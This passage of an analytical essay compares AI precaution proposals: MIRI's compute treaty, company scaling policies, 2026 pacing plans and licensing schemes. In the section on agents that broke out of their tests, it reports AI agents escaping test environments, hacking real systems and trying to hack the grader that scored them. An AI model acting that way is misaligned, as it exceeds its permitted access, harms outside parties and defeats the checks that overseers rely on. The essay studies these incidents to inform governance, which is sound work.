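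To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the 50 percent utilisation that MIRI assumes in its cost estimates, 16 H100s perform roughly 8 × 10^15 operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size is too slow for a forbidden new training run, because it would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But it could reach the treaty's limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model in about five months, and the 10^22 operations at which a training run requires inspectors in about two weeks.

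Better algorithms would weaken any fixed ceiling on training compute. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations five years from the start could produce a model that would initially have needed about 240 times as much compute. A later analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the compute needed might fall by a factor as high as 60 each year for developers who are catching up. Because of this progress, the treaty also restricts research into better training methods, though its drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

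The treaty makes its burden of proof explicit by having the parties "assume" that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence. The United States and China could each veto proposed changes, so the limits would stay if the two disagreed about relaxing them. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk.

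MIRI's conditions for lifting the restrictions are more concrete than the Statement's. They may include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A global, monitored development project would also have to exist. MIRI expects that this could take decades. The conditions don't include public buy-in, so governments would make the decision, and people under governments they can't vote out would have no say.

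### Undefined, unreachable or too powerful

The Statement's critics objected that its signatories wanted to ban something nobody had defined precisely. Even the institute's own definitions differed. The Statement's preamble refers to AI that outperforms humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release refers to "most" tasks, a much lower threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill sets an even lower one. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that OpenAI's president thought might already qualify as AGI, so the bill's definition could cover systems that companies already sell.

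Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to regulate. Tegmark is right that a demand can come before a definition, but Ball's point matters once someone has to write the law. An inspector can check a worker's age, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, had already argued that prohibitions need definitions "as crisp as possible", and that computing power is easy to count. MIRI's ceilings provide a crisp rule, but they also forbid many models that are nowhere near superintelligence. Someone who signed the Statement because it didn't restrict ordinary AI might reasonably refuse to support the treaty.

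A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's conditions, and suggested that they amounted to a more or less permanent ban. Many technologies, such as commercial aviation, would meet them now, but mostly because people have used them for decades. A ban on building superintelligence would prevent people from gaining that kind of experience with it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball made the same point by asking how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first.

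The Statement doesn't require proof, and engineers often become confident in a design before they build it. Researchers could test their theories on weaker systems and see whether the predictions hold as the systems improve. But some dangers may appear only in systems too capable for people to stop. MIRI's researchers expect this, which is one reason they want such a long halt. The first condition can probably be met if someone finds a theory of AI behaviour that works at every level of capability, but probably not if safety always remains a matter of trial and error. The second condition could still fail even if the first were met.

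Ball worried mainly about power. He reasoned that if the ban can end only after someone shows that superintelligence is safe, governments would have to create an official institution to develop it. That institution would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology ever made, and the governments controlling it would also control armies and police. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

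Mowshowitz doubted that governments had to choose between such a monopoly and building superintelligence as soon as possible. MIRI's researchers answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and propose safeguards such as shared control and transparency.

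This reply shows that a race also concentrates power, but not that the treaty's institutions would be safe. Ball's objection applies mainly to ending the ban, because enforcing it requires inspectors, who can do harm but don't control a superintelligence. But MIRI's conditions for lifting the restrictions include a global development project much like the institution Ball feared. A permanent ban would avoid that project, though it would give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do.

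### The test case

In the test case, a developer wants to train a model stronger than any yet released, and reviewers' estimates of the chance of losing control of it range from 0.1 to 10 percent. The Statement restricts only superintelligence, so if the model would fall short of that, training could start immediately, even if the most pessimistic reviewers are right. The developer couldn't start training a superintelligent model, because estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred are not a consensus. Even if all the reviewers settled on 0.1 percent, most scientists would have to regard that as safe, and the public would have to agree, before training could start.

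Probably nobody could tell beforehand whether the model would be superintelligent, and the Statement has no rule for that case. Mowshowitz reads it as forbidding anything with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, so the reviewers would also need to estimate that chance. The Declaration would at least require an independent review before development if the model was highly autonomous and not obviously controllable.

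Under MIRI's treaty, the reviewers' estimates would make no difference. A model stronger than any yet released would almost certainly need more than 10^24 operations, so the developer could not train it until the United States and China agreed to raise the ceiling.

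## Preparing to slow down: conditional commitments and the 2026 pacing proposals

A ban on superintelligence would take effect before anyone had built a dangerous system. AI companies have mostly offered a conditional precaution instead. They keep developing their models, test them for dangerous abilities, and promise to add safeguards or halt development if the tests find any.

In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, heads of government and the chief executive of Anthropic proposed ways to prepare the whole industry for a slowdown. Most of these proposals are called "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. He uses the word to mean choosing how fast development proceeds, and going slower when institutions can't keep up. He adds that nobody yet knows how pacing would work.

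### Promises with a trigger

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would need, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and some AI laws now build on them.

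In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies jointly promised that each would define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Read literally, this is a prohibition, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so a company could comply by setting a threshold it never expects to reach.

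OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one as one that could create unprecedented new pathways. Both require safeguards before deployment, but a Critical capability also requires them during development, so it is the level that can delay training.

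How precautionary such a promise is depends largely on what counts as reaching a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Anthropic had used a similar test in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Both companies acted because they couldn't show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong precaution does, although the usual consequence is better safeguards rather than a halt.

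Later that month OpenAI did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had also reached outside systems during a test, so the threshold may not have been the main reason for the pause. OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announced changes made the safeguards stricter, but OpenAI was still revising the terms of its own promise just as they began to matter.

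### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one company stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead. The strictest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

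The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that many people still took the promise to be binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

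The current version, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
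- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The rule for a company in the lead is a strong precaution while it applies, but it also lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a rival could end the delay by catching up long before anyone had shown that the model was safe. In a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a delay.

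It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The policy's threshold is a doubling, but Anthropic measures it against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Under a July revision, a speed-up from AI doesn't count if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. METR's figure therefore doesn't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

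Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave another reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but the problem affects any conditional commitment. When a positive test result would seriously hurt the company that runs the test, a negative one is weaker evidence of safety.

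Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company probably wouldn't have kept.

### Tools for a later slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that automated AI research would speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone and nobody has the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing.

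The letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that nobody had to slow down as a result.

This is weak precaution with a small but definite request. Its best justification is that the tools take time to build. Suppose governments need two years to set up inspections that let rival countries check each other's compliance, and the first clear sign of danger comes one year before a disaster. Governments that wait for the sign won't have inspections ready until a year after the disaster, however willing they are to act. If they start early and the danger never comes, they lose only the cost of the preparations, so even someone who thinks the risk is quite low could support starting early.

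The signatories left open who would decide to use the tools, and on what evidence. They also don't seem to agree on how soon to use them. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. A government could do what the letter requests by funding verification research for a decade, without ever slowing AI development.

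### Agents that broke out of their tests

The employees based their case on a forecast about automated research and mentioned no accidents. By September, advocates of pacing could cite incidents from that summer. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal test environments, and some had hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

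The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

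Because of these incidents, part of the argument is now about prevention rather than precaution. Developers know that agents can escape a test and attack outsiders, so a rule requiring stronger containment would address an established cause of harm. The catastrophe is still a projection, which assumes that agents will become much more capable while developers fail to correct their behaviour. The figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own estimate.

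Even so, the incidents are better evidence than a survey of worried researchers, because they would have been unlikely if developers could reliably control their agents. They also weaken Andrew Ng's objection to the 2023 pause letter, that he saw no realistic way for AI to escape. There is now one documented way, although breaking into another company's computers is much easier than evading every attempt to shut a system down.

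The incidents also expose a weakness in conditional commitments. A company that relies on tests to find a dangerous ability must be able to run those tests safely, and some of these accidents happened during testing.

### A meeting of states

On September 21, 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not represented. The leaders referred directly to the incidents, describing AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

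They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN member states "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Unlike most declarations, the Call has a trigger, but it leads only to a meeting, and the developer could keep training in the meantime. The leaders didn't specify the thresholds or what the states should do once they had met. Testing would be compulsory, but nothing in the text prevents a company from releasing a model that does badly. A meeting could still be useful, because governments that already have a forum and shared measurements can agree on a halt faster than governments without them. The Call is a middle form of precaution because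 it sets out a procedure but no protective measure.

Two days later, Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that fears about controlling AI did not justify a pause or new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Call proposes an institution rather than a pause, but that institution would need the cooperation of a government that had just rejected new global governance.

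### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe and letting third parties confirm that they are, rather than halting training.

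He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 pause answers the technical case for it better than the political one, because the Future of Life Institute also wanted time to build regulators, and that work didn't depend on how capable the models were.

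In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main provisions:

- Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would check whether safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
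- The government could block releases, internal use and training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public".
- A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this wait substantially.

The burden of proof differs between the provisions. To stop a model as an unacceptable risk, the government would presumably have to prove that it is one. But Amodei also favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under that rule, the developer of a model above the threshold would have to show that its safeguards had improved to match, which is strong precaution for the most capable systems. According to CyberScoop, he preferred such blocks to limits on computing power because they give companies a reason to build safer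 technology.

The waiting period doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. It applies to every sufficiently advanced model and ends on a set date unless the agency extends it. It is meant to keep each new model from being used immediately to build its successor, since Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human understanding.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the law.

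| Proposal | What sets it off | What follows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | A capability level that safeguards don't yet match | A pause, with exceptions | Safeguards in place |
| Anthropic's policy since then | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Delay | A strong safety case, precautions equal to rivals', or loss of the lead |
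| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing specified | Work on tools | Not stated |
| Call for Control | A crossed capability threshold | A meeting of states | Not stated |
| Amodei's power to block | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards | A halt to training or use | Better safeguards, by implication |
| Amodei's waiting period | Any significantly more capable frontier model | No use in improving later models | 60 to 90 days, or longer if extended |

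### What Anthropic does already, and how much time it buys

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei wrote that no incident caused this delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough.

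In February, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the end of November, Anthropic, which no longer promised to pause, was holding back both a training run and releases. Whether the six-week delay is significant depends on how it is measured. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race this close, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model's estimate was a little too low. Both may be right, because the company can lose sales for six weeks while its research continues.

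| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research |
| Cap of 15 percent on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the figure for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. The project also favours stronger measures. But if the estimates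 are even roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for.

### Why not a pause?

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states counts against a pause by democracies alone, but not against one that China joins. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could. This would use up some of the American lead, which he thinks is far shorter than the years that safety requires. The benefits of AI are a reason to keep any pause short rather than to rule one out.

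The main disagreement is therefore about safety. Amodei thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That commitment reverses the default of strong precaution. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe.

### Too late or too early

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against stopping only when a model looks too dangerous to deploy. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. By the time a company stops, a thief could steal the nearly finished model or the methods for building it, and governments might have too little time left to reach an international agreement. A promise to stop later is also hard to believe,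 whereas slowing down now shows rivals that the company is serious.

His comparison assumes that the driver can see the edge. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and likens Anthropic's offer to that driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

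The reply is that a halt without good evidence wouldn't last. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. More than nine months after strengthening its protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. A company that stopped alone at that stage would seem to be "crying wolf", and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

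Karnofsky's reply is convincing about a company acting alone, but less so about a law that binds every company. Westover's alternatives are mostly laws, such as a rule that developers can't use a model for AI research until six months after they build it. Karnofsky also doubted that policymakers were willing to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe, and Kratsios's answer to the Security Council suggests that the White House, at least, wasn't willing. But Karnofsky wrote before the summer's incidents, which gave governments evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own risk assessment. Westover considers those incidents enough proof that development at full speed is unsafe.

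A fixed waiting period partly avoids both problems. It starts before anyone has found a danger, so it can't come too late in the way a threshold can, and a short one is a small enough burden that companies might keep to it. But a wait long enough to satisfy Westover would be a far greater burden and would revive the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

### The test case

In the test case, neither Pacing the Frontier nor the Call for Control would prevent the developer from starting to train the model. If the finished model crossed a threshold, states might meet to discuss it.

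Under Anthropic's current policy, whether the company would have to delay the run depends on its competitors. If the model would be highly capable and no rival was close, Anthropic would have to wait, because the inconclusive tests of the model's predecessor would not amount to a strong argument for safety. If a careless rival was close behind, Anthropic could proceed. If OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability, as with Astra, its framework might delay the run until the company had sufficient safeguards for development.

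Amodei's law would first require a risk assessment. If the government had to show that the risk was above 1 percent, this evidence would not be enough and training would begin. The same evidence would probably stop the run if the model was above a capability threshold and the developer had to show that its safeguards had kept up. The waiting period would apply only after training, and would keep the model out of research on its successors for two or three months. It would not protect against a model that escaped during training or in its first week of other work.

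## Permission before development: licensing and the duty to show safety

Amodei's waiting period would expire unless an agency extended it, whereas a licence requirement forbids the activity until an authority approves it.

Normally a company may train and sell a model unless a law forbids it, and a government that wants to intervene has to act first and give reasons. Under licensing, the company needs permission first, and it can't go ahead if the authority hasn't decided or finds the evidence evenly balanced. Licensing therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, whatever the developer is required to prove.

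The strength of the precaution in a licensing rule depends on how much proof of safety it requires. In many places, anyone who pays a fee can get a fishing licence, while a company that wants to sell a new medicine usually needs years of clinical trials. Both the angler and the company need permission in advance, but only the company has to show that its product is safe enough, as strong precaution requires.

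### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licences for AI, including the AI Now Institute, often point to older industries where companies need approval. Regulators in those industries ask for quite different kinds of evidence.

A company developing a medicine in the United States faces two checks. Before testing it on people, the company sends laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to stop the trial. Before selling it, the company must provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the medicine works, and show that it is safe for its intended use. The FDA weighs harms against benefits and has no general numerical limit on risk, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

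Drug trials can miss rare harms. If *n* tests produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. So if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect almost 1 in 1,000 people, or up to 10,000 among 10 million users. Regulators accept this risk partly because doctors report side effects after approval and the company can withdraw the drug.

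Aviation has a much stricter limit. Under American and European guidance, any failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure, so manufacturers calculate it instead. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, they fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

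Nuclear regulators also rely on calculation. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the American figure for reactor designs as an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to certain other risks of death that people already face. Americans' average risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year when the commission adopted the goal, so under the goal a nearby reactor could add about 1 in 2 million a year.

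Core damage has been more frequent in practice than the calculated figure. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair, because these were older designs and most were outside the United States, but the calculation also leaves out any accidents that engineers didn't think to include.

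| Industry | When permission is needed | Main evidence | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Before human trials and before sale | Laboratory and animal results, then controlled trials | None in general; benefits must outweigh harms |
| Airliners | Before carrying passengers | Engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights | About one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for each type of failure |
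| Reactors | Before construction and before operation | Accident calculations, design reviews and inspections | Core damage less than once in 10,000 years |

The medicine model suits AI harms that appear gradually and that a company can stop by withdrawing its product. It fits loss of control poorly, because the company may no longer be able to withdraw the product. Aviation and nuclear power are closer comparisons for that danger, but their safety methods depend on parts whose failure rates engineers have measured.

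### What the AI proposals would license

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above some threshold of capability and be able to take the licence away. Developers would have to meet safety standards, such as testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check that they did. His written testimony covered both development and release, but mentioned registration as an alternative to licensing.

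That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have an independent oversight body license companies developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions concern how a company works, so a company could meet them and might get a licence for a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

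The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the senators' bill of September 2025, is weaker in form, but it would prohibit the release of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer joined a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over code, training data and model weights on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

The testers would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that did terribly. The bill mentions licensing only as one of several forms of oversight, including certification, that the energy secretary would cover in a plan sent to Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

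Dean Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason (2025) reported. The text gives the secretary no explicit veto, but it sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define "participate", so a secretary could probably delay a model by asking for more material. Hawley himself called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

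The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's custody. MIRI's main complaint, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, is that developers wouldn't have to disclose anything before training or internal use, even though a superintelligent system could be dangerous before release. The bill does count a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary might be able to request information at that point, but would first have to know there was something to ask about.

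Most of the American proposals from 2026 would not require a licence. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act* covers models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would register these models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release. They would have to give notice but would not need approval. A draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a compulsory evaluation programme, much like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed.

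Other proposals let the government stop a company after finding a danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

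The senators were also considering whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would shift part of the burden to developers, who would have to show that they had been careful, but the government would still have to judge a model unsafe before blocking it.

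Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's October framework combines federal standards with "continuous" testing and independent audits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards. NIST's existing voluntary framework for AI risk doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, as Wasil and colleagues point out. Someone would have to set that limit before the audits could work like a safety licence.

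The Trump administration's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Yet OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration gave it "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as government approval in practice. If so, it is licensing without a published standard, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had to show that the model was safe or the government had to find a reason for concern.

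The Future of Life Institute demanded far more during the UN meetings of September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to introduce licensing that forces companies to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe", both before development and before release. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Taken literally, a guarantee leaves no room for doubt, so it is a higher standard than the institute's "beyond a reasonable doubt" of 2023, and one that no aircraft or medicine could meet. Aguirre may have meant a legal guarantee, under which the company accepts responsibility if something goes wrong, but that would commit the company to paying for damage without requiring it to show that its systems are safe.

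| Proposal | What needs permission | Who decides | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Development and release above a capability threshold | A new agency | That it meets safety standards |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models and models for risky uses | An independent oversight body | That it has the required safety programmes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Release above 10^26 operations | The Department of Energy | That it takes part in testing |
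| Warner's bill, 2026 | Nothing, but release waits at least 21 days | Nobody | That it has registered the model and shared the weights |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, 2026 | Nothing, but the government can block a release | The government, then a court | Possibly that it has taken reasonable steps |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Development and release | Each country | A guarantee of safety and control |

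A release licence can rely on tests of the finished model, while a training licence has to rely on forecasts. But only a training licence would protect people from a system that escapes during development, as some did in the summer of 2026.

### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a developer might have to prove. Under "affirmative safety", regulators choose categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each. Developers must then provide evidence that their activities stay below those levels, and failing to find a danger isn't sufficient evidence.

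Their sample limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for major harm from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative. The table leaves out the period each number covers, which matters a great deal. If the limit for loss of control applied to each model separately, and companies trained 100 models that each just met it, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

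Even a limit of 1 in 100,000 is not obviously strict when the risk is human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it allows an expected loss of 80,000 lives. The limit looks cautious compared with AI researchers' risk estimates, but much less so compared with the risk society accepts from a nuclear reactor.

Behavioural evidence of safety would come from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps to train a model, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to give answers that satisfy the novice. Internal evidence could come from a harder test. A developer receives models with identical outputs, some of which would disobey when nobody was watching, and has to identify those by examining their internal workings. Developmental evidence would be a mathematical proof that a training method yields safe systems. Regulators would also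 look at the company itself, including its security against theft and its emergency plans.

Wasil and colleagues put special weight on understanding. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 Challenger disaster. Seals on the space shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident, and NASA found this reassuring. Feynman argued that the seals were not behaving as designed, so earlier luck was "no guarantee". Someone could make the same argument about the AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 and did little damage.

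Andrea Miotti (2025) had already used the idea against the companies' own safety policies in *Taking control*, a paper first written for the British AI summit of 2023. Miotti objects that these policies rely only on tests for dangerous capabilities. Development continues until auditors show that a model is dangerous, so the burden of proof stays with the people who want to stop it. Passing the tests also shows little unless auditors have a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each, and Miotti argues that nobody has either.

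The criticism was fair when a company acted only on clear evidence of danger. It is less fair to the tests that Anthropic used in 2025 and OpenAI used in 2026, when they strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. A capability test can support a case for safety if the model fails by a wide margin and the testers have tried hard to make it succeed. The response to an unclear result matters most, and Miotti's proposal would require the developer to stop.

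That proposal would license companies to train AI above a "danger threshold" of compute only if they showed that it was safe. Above a second threshold, provisionally 10^24 operations, it would ban all AI development except by one international research project.

### Can anyone produce the evidence?

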